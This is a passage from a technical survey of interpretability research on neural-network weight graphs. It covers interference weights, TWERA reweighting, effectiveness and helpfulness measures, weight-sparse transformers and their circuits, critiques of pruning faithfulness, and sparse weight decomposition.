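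Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such clues reveal by trying to identify features without reading any text. They could see the weights and which features were active on an example. For one feature, the main contributions came from earlier features whose own weights pointed to semicolons, years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations, and its top examples did include the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a real prediction, but seeing the active features made it easier. Features in the first layer mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which of them are active reveals much of the text. In some other trials, the researchers therefore didn't let themselves see which first-layer features were active.

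They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They started from the features that matter most for this task and followed the largest virtual weights back through one attention head to features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so in this case the largest weights did point to the right connections.

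### How unrelated features become connected

The three features at 120 degrees, described earlier, show how the largest weights can go wrong. Suppose a circuit has to pass each feature on unchanged, so that "car" activates a later "car" feature and nothing else. If all the directions have length 1, and each feature's output direction is the same as the input direction of its later counterpart, the virtual weights are:

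| From \ to | Car | Dog | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The circuit needs only the three weights on the diagonal. The other six are interference weights, and a reader who took them at face value would conclude that the network uses cars as evidence against dogs.

In this small example, the real weights are larger than the interference, but that need not be true in a model with thousands of features. In a space with 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative. If a feature is compared with 4,096 such directions, at least one dot product will almost always be above 0.2 in size. A real connection with a weight of 0.1 would be hard to find among so many accidental ones.

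### Global weights in Anthropic's models

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for connections that hold on every prompt, which they call global weights. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and add to the output of every later MLP layer. They calculate a virtual weight by adding up the earlier feature's output directions for all the layers in between and taking the dot product with the later feature's input direction. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

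One feature in this model makes it more likely to name a game. The researchers listed the feature's largest virtual weights and found that many connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They then brought in data on which features are active together, using a score called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

TWERA = virtual weight × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

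For example, suppose the target feature has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and three other features connect to it:

| Source | Activations | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 2, 2 | −5 | 0 |

B has a larger weight than A but is never active at the same time as the target, so its score is zero. When the researchers sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. A connection to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts disappeared.

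The score misses features that successfully suppress the target, because they are never active alongside it. Source C, for example, scores zero even though it may be the reason that the target is inactive on the last two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found another weakness: many connections with tiny virtual weights had high TWERA scores. So besides removing interference, the score can rank connections more by the statistics of the text than by the weights.

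The researchers also checked how common unused weights are by taking 1,000 features from their study of addition and running about 150 million tokens through the model. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers call this result suggestive because some of these connections might matter on text outside the sample.

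Global weights worked best on a narrow subject. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and used the virtual weights between them without reweighting. Most of the edges made sense. For instance, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and features for numbers ending in 7 and 8 both fed into features for answers ending in 5. This graph also depended on data, which determined which features to keep. Outside such cases, the researchers mostly found global connections difficult to understand. They attribute this to interference and to attention, since these virtual weights leave out any influence that attention carries between positions.

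### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the correct connections in a real language model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies networks small enough that the correct connections are known. The simplest is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. It has 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are part of the intended circuit.

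They give two main definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight, which is the weight the network would have if it did not need to squeeze its features together. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the network's loss (a measure of its errors). The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, but the weight is real under the second because the network does worse without it.

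When the researchers trained the network twice from different starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. But in this simple network, someone could find most of the real weights just by looking for large ones. A more complicated version, with 128 randomly connected features in 16 dimensions, was more like a real language model. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, but only if the researchers stopped training early. They ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

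They also tested ways of telling real weights from misleading ones that take little compute, including TWERA and the size of the weight. These looked more promising when judged by how much useful weight they kept than by how many real weights they found, since many real weights matter very little. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later did better on this kind of toy model with a method that learns a ranking of the weights. Setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero gave the network a lower loss than keeping all its weights, as expected if some weights do harm.

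It's less clear that a summary should leave interference out. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that make a network give wrong answers. They think interference probably matters less than the real weights for making AI systems safe, but are not fully convinced. This doubt is important because weight graphs are wanted partly for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where features that are normally never active together might be.

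### A tiny language model with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for the same effect in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. It has no biases or normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

The graph's nodes are the 4,096 tokens in the model's vocabulary, 1,024 positions in the text, 4,096 transcoder features and 4,096 outputs, one for each possible next token. The number of virtual weights follows from these figures:

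| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 16.8 |
| Token or position to output, through one of four heads | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that affect where a head attends | 104.9 |

Together these make up the 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The original matrices determine all the virtual weights, so training could not adjust them one at a time.

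Turner and colleagues' first example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths make "utions" unlikely, and "E" is the only continuation that all the paths make somewhat more likely. This example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

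### Effective weights and helpful weights

Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads to an output,

effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × average of [*s*² × *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the activation of the source and *p* is the probability the model gives to the target token. The average runs over about 537 million tokens. Take a source that is active, with *s* = 1, on one token in a thousand. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 18,000 times as much. So a large weight can be almost irrelevant if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

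A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is ablated. The loss on a token is −ln(probability given to the correct token), measured in nats. Suppose a weight raises the probability of "E" from 27% to 50%. Ablating it raises the loss by 0.62 nats when "E" is correct and lowers the loss by 0.38 nats when it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful overall if "E" is correct more than 38% of the time in these contexts. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of data.

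For "IN", ranking the weights by effectiveness works much better than ranking them by size. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights point to Chinese punctuation and to the codes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness, in turn, doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. A feature for the ends of words, especially French words, has its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

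Another feature shows how badly someone can misread a list of raw weights. It is strongly active only at line breaks, mostly in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, the weight from the line-break token is small, and the weights from other white space are strongly negative. Position has little net effect, because a second set of weights that runs through attention nearly cancels the variation in the position weights. Attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public", activates the feature. This input is about equally strong at line breaks and at other white space, but the negative weights keep the feature from responding strongly to other white space. Turner and colleagues found this explanation by looking at the most effective weights, most of which were negative.

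To test this more widely, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cut-off in effectiveness separates them cleanly.

### Why removing weights is not enough

If most virtual weights are unimportant, a researcher could delete them and read what is left. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

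| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

These drops in performance are small. The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability, so removing 85% of the virtual weights loses about 1.4% of the improvement from training. The remaining graph still has 50 million weights, about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, makes performance much worse.

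A better score might allow more pruning, but probably not enough. Helpfulness is the most direct measure of whether a weight matters, and 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness. That figure alone is weak evidence, because pure noise would also make about half the weights positive. But tens of per cent remain even after counting only the weights whose effect is statistically clear.

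A summary can be smaller if it ignores weights that help only slightly. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights is about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones, and most of that benefit comes from a small share of the helpful weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights would keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would keep 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

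They conclude that the graph needs a better basis, meaning a different choice of nodes. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose the model has learned that a token that ends a word usually comes before a token that begins one. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, connecting every pair takes a million weights. With one node for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001. In the current graph, each of the million weights may help slightly, so deleting weights alone could not produce the simpler description.

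This explanation is plausible, but Turner and colleagues have not found such a basis. Their transcoder had some polysemantic features, and the attention heads probably each had several functions, so there is room for improvement. The model also differs greatly from those in practical use, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Other researchers look for a better starting point by training networks to have few connections or by splitting the weights themselves into components.

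### Concept graphs for images

Evidence from image models is more favourable. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders for three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP learned from images with captions, DINO from images without labels, and the third model, called ViT, from labelled images.

The researchers multiply each virtual weight by how often the two features are active together, so the global graph needs data as well as weights, although the paper describes it as recoverable directly from the weights. The full graph is too complex for people to interpret, so the researchers extract a smaller one for each class. They start from the features that images of the class activate most in the last layer, then work backwards along the strongest edges.

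To test the graphs, they ablated the ten highest-ranked concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this with rankings based on the raw weights alone, on joint activity alone, and on chance:

| Model | No ablation | Random concepts | Raw weights | Joint activity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
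| ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In every model, the combined ranking found more important concepts than ranking by weights or activations alone. So the weights contain information that the activations do not, and the activations help to filter it. However, the test shows only that the graph identifies nodes that matter, not that the edges between them are correct. Ablating random concepts also raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

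The researchers then used the graphs to look for shortcuts, which are features a model relies on even though they have no real connection to the class. They searched for concepts that have a large weight to a class but rarely appear in images of it. In the ViT model, they found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. These examples are convincing because earlier work had already identified both as shortcuts. But a large weight between features that seldom occur together is also typical of interference, and the reweighting removes only some of that. A new candidate would need an ablation test before anyone could call it a shortcut.

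### Descriptions from weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, come closer to using weights alone. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature in three steps:

1. Calculate the weight from every token to the feature, and keep only tokens whose weights are extreme outliers, at least four standard deviations from the average.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
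3. Run the model on each candidate token and discard any that do not activate the feature.

The method needs no text beyond the transcoder's training text. Its last step must still run the model to remove connections that exist only in the weights.

The method produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the remaining features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. A language model acting as judge rated the method's descriptions about as good as those based on top examples, or better, at identifying text that activates the feature. They were worse at covering everything that activates it.

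For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens, which does use a dataset. It finds the earlier tokens that contribute to a feature through attention and hides the rest. One Gemma feature seemed to respond to a mix of things until hiding the other tokens showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite, with words like "this" or "former". CircuitLens also groups a feature's examples by which earlier features and attention heads caused them. In layer 7 of Gemma, the average feature had 4.5 such groups. Many of these supposedly single-concept nodes may therefore still be polysemantic.

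Both methods, and the older ones they were compared with, scored poorly on tests of whether changing a feature affects the model's output as its description implies. The researchers suggest that several features contribute to each function, so changing one has little effect. A good name for a node is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

### Scores that predict ablation

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do predict the effects of removal, but with a different kind of graph. Its nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of features, and it needs no transcoder. The researchers run the model on a prompt and fix its non-linear steps at the values from that run. An edge into an MLP layer then measures how strongly an earlier component's output drives the layer's neurons. An edge into an attention head measures how much an earlier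 component changes which positions the head attends to. Every edge depends on the prompt, so this is an attribution graph and not a weight graph.

To test the edges, they added up each component's influence on all later attention heads over 1,000 sentences and, separately, its influence on all later MLP layers. They then removed the component's output from the input to those heads or layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the two measures ranked components in much the same order, with rank correlations within a layer between 0.72 and 0.96, where 1 means exactly the same order.

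This is strong evidence that the scores identify important components, but it tests only the total of a component's outgoing edges. To test individual edges, the researchers used a circuit that earlier work had established by intervening in GPT-2 small. When a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, the circuit supplies the other. For example, it completes "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". For each of three known connections between types of attention head, the expected type appeared in at least 95% of cases, usually among the top three.

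Components in the model's first layer also scored high on this task. When the researchers switched to similar sentences in which no name repeats, the heads in the known circuit appeared much less often among the strongest inputs, but the first-layer components ranked as high as before. Those components seem to contribute roughly the same amount to every prompt, whatever the task. Their edges look just as strong as the circuit's, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by comparing results on the two sets of sentences.

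## Training networks with few connections

Graphs of learned features still have millions of edges, partly because an ordinary network connects almost everything to almost everything else. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that even the raw weight graph, without any summary, has few edges.

### Keeping only the largest weights

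The models are small transformers that learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. They begin with all the weights and keep fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two, which are currently 0.9 and −0.5. If the next step (much larger here than in practice) changes the four to 0.9, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the 0.6 is kept along with the 0.9, and the other two are set to zero. Training therefore searches for a good pattern of connections as well as good values for them.

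Few connections should also discourage superposition. If a network spreads a concept over 50 channels (numbers in the residual stream), every neuron that uses the concept needs 50 weights to read it. When each neuron has only a handful of weights, the network saves weights by giving the concept its own channel.

Gao and colleagues also limited the non-zero activations at each point to at most a quarter of the total and made the attention heads unusually small. They added a separate table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. The table is easy to interpret but not sparse, with about 4.2 million entries for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

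### Finding the circuit for a task

Even the sparse models have far too many connections to read at once, so the researchers pruned each model down to a circuit, the part that performs one task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer takes input from a residual channel or adds output to one. An edge is a non-zero weight.

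The pruning method learns one number for each node and keeps the nodes whose number is positive. It minimises

loss on the task + *k* × number of nodes kept

where *k* sets how strongly to favour small circuits. Removed nodes stay at their average activation. The researchers then take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

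One comparison used a sparse model and a dense (ordinary) model that predict code about equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To follow it, one needs to know a little more about attention. Each position in the text supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares. The circuit then works as follows:

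1. In this code, a string opens with a bracket and a quote mark, which together form one token. The tokens for single and double quotes put different numbers into the residual stream.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. Another is positive for the double quote and negative for the single one, so it gives the type.
3. In a later attention head, the detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the head draws mainly on the opening quote.
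4. The head copies the type to the current position, where a positive number favours a closing double quote and a negative number favours a single one.

Some made-up numbers show why this works. Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening quote's share of the attention is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 10), or about 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single quote, so the two types are easy to tell apart.

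The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit from the weights without having the task in mind. On ordinary code, some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning, but others also responded to something else.

The bracket circuit described earlier is harder to find. After it averages the "open bracket" signal, a second attention head applies a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

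| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but the real model makes both mistakes. Studying the sparse model led to the correct prediction that ordinary dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists.

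The researchers reduced this circuit to its final size partly by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling two nodes to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217, so the researchers think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple. They can only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

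### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, so in principle researchers could offset the worse predictions by making models larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips used for AI are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they lose most of that speed when a matrix has only a few scattered non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

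Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will train leading models this way. They mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: developing more efficient training methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

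The researchers made a first attempt at the latter using "bridges". A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's activations and back. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

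To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they set the channel for quote type to the value it would have for a single quote, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information in a direction the bridge can find, but they don't show that it computes this information through the same edges.

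### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. In early experiments, they tried replacing each removed node's activation with values from other text, a test that was much harder to pass than mean ablation. But they argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help it.

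In February 2026, Jacob Drori reported evidence against this kind of reassurance. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks, two about pronouns and one about question marks. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks, but on the question-mark task only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

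Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsensical task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence beginning with a man's name and "when" after one beginning with a woman's name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The real behaviour therefore gave a smaller circuit, but a researcher could still mistake the 30-node circuit for something the model had learned.

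Removing nodes can create a behaviour the model never had, partly because a node's activation depends on the nodes before it, so its meaning can change when they are gone. One node was positive for men's names in the full model, but in the pruned model it was negative for women's names. Another identified questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. In one of the pronoun circuits, pruning had removed everything that determines where an attention head attends, although in the full model this head attends mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names, so attending equally everywhere gave the same result.

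Normalisation also helps a pruned circuit look better than it should. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, which compensates when pruning shrinks the activations. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct answer, and the stream's size is 20. After rescaling, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning leaves one of these nodes and shrinks the stream's size to 2, the signal is still 1/2 = 0.5. Dividing by the original size would give 1/20 = 0.05. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

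The most worrying result is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs that the full model handles well. In sentences like "when Mia fell, Leo helped", the next word should be "her", which refers to the first name. The examples used for pruning always had one man's name and one woman's, so a circuit could do well on them by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, as in "when Mia fell, Rita helped". On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had captured a rule that the full model was evidently not relying on.

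Someone who read one of these circuits would confidently make a wrong prediction. The bracket circuit is more credible because its predictions were correct in the full model, but that result doesn't show that the pruning method works in general.

The two studies removed nodes differently. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations. Drori later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism may therefore apply less strongly to Gao and colleagues' circuits.

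A researcher who works on splitting weights into components replied that their group had seen similar problems, because a search can exploit the cancelling errors described earlier. For example, if removing one node raises the score of the correct answer by 3 and removing another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, and neither node appears to matter. The researcher proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or the subset that does the most damage. Either test would often remove one of the two nodes without the other and reveal the mistake. The search for the most damaging subset needs limits, such as using the same subset for a whole batch of inputs. Otherwise it can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of search, called adversarial ablation, when training their summaries.

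Drori's conclusion was only about the pruning method, which can produce misleading circuits whether or not sparse training makes the underlying network easier to understand. Drori recommended finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse training without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters on any text, not only on one task. They removed only that weight and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 descriptions from the passages containing these tokens, written as short Python functions.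 One weight from Gao and colleagues' model, for instance, matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a description, the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The inverse is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the description does *not* apply. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

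Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0020. Restoring it where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0017, so the inverse is 0.15. The score is 0.85, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.15, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

A description that applies to every token would get a perfect score but explain nothing, so the researchers reject any description that applies to more than half of the text. This limit is generous, but a random description covering half the text would score only about 0.5.

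With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit the sample text by luck. To guard against this, the researchers divided their text into 12 slices. They used one to write and choose the description, one for a single check on new text, and the other ten for a stricter test. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score over the ten slices reaches the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. They applied this to Gao and colleagues' sparse model, to a sparse and a dense model of Drori's, and to Pythia-70m, another dense model. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed:

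| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, which matches none of these columns. A conference abstract for the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Those figures are the results for one new slice. The robust rates are more reliable, because about half the variation in scores between weights in Pythia-70m came from the choice of text. In the sparse models, the choice of text accounted for only 10 to 15%.

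This supports sparse training in a way that the circuits cannot, because removing one weight at a time does not let a search build new behaviour from the weights that remain. Drori's two models also have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is probably due to sparsity. However, few individual weights in a dense model have much effect, and small effects are hard to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size and report that sparse models still did better, but the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights were robustly interpretable.

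Individual weights can also show details that a neuron's name leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. The descriptions of its nine input weights show that some matter mainly for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation for these verbs, while others lower it for verbs like "thought" and "believed".

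Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the better model have no robust description. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher, because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the four models stayed in the same order. The method describes only when a weight matters, so a reader with a correct description of every weight would still have to work out what each one does and how they combine.

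### Pruning an ordinary network

Because sparse training takes so much compute, it would be useful if removing weights from a trained network had the same benefit. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, using vision transformers that classify ImageNet photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the networks to recover some accuracy, and compared them with the originals.

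Pruning made the weight graph easier to divide into clusters. Like Filan's team, Zhang subtracted the network's n-cut from the average n-cut of its shuffled copies. The difference was 0.27 for the original network, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights and 1.03 after removing 90%. At 70%, the difference fell to 0.33 when shuffling left the zero weights in place, so most of the added structure lay in their positions.

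However, the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller in the pruned networks, and were still too large to read. In the original network, the average circuit for a class used 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the pruned networks, circuits used between 15.6% and 15.9%, and they overlapped just as much with the circuits for other classes.

Zhang took several precautions against the problems Drori had found. The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang also prevented normalisation from amplifying the surviving signals beyond their original scale. Without this limit, circuits in the pruned networks could look smaller than those in the original network. Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to match their networks equally well.

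Zhang also tested whether each circuit contains the weights its class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the network's weights without retraining, then restored those inside one class's circuit. Over 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the drop in the probability the network gave the class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For American alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the circuit.

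These results also show that a circuit's apparent size depends on what one counts. Counted in weights, circuits were about three times smaller after 70% pruning and nine times smaller after 90%, but only because there were fewer weights everywhere. If 20 nodes connect to 20 others in a dense network, there are 400 edges. If only one weight in 100 is non-zero, there are about four edges, but the reader still has 40 nodes to understand. Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference is also a count of edges, so some of it may have the same cause. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on the two pronoun tasks, which suggests that sparse training does more than remove edges, subject to the doubts about pruning.

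Zhang explains the difference by suggesting that a network can organise itself around sparse connections while it learns, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation that has already formed. This is plausible but untested, because Zhang did not train a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, further training finished language models with up to 7 billion parameters while encouraging sparse attention. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of their attention connections, and circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLP layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active in a language model's MLP layers, instead of how many weights are non-zero, and reports that most neurons then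 had a single meaning and formed compact circuits.

### Rewriting a dense matrix as two sparse ones

Pruning keeps a network's original neurons and channels, which may be the wrong nodes. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also start from a finished dense model, but they add new nodes. They approximate each weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

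*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

This places a row of new units between the inputs and outputs that the old weights connected directly. The non-zero entries in *A* connect inputs to the new units, and those in *B* connect the new units to outputs. In the earlier example, one new unit could replace the million weights between tokens that end a word and tokens that begin one.

Finding the best pair of matrices for a given number of non-zero weights is too hard to do exactly, so the method alternates between improving *A* and improving *B*. It usually judges the fit on a small sample of the model's activations, but it can also work from the weights alone. When very few non-zero weights were allowed, the weights-only version came closer to the original matrix but made the model's predictions worse, because it used some of its limited connections for inputs that seldom occur.

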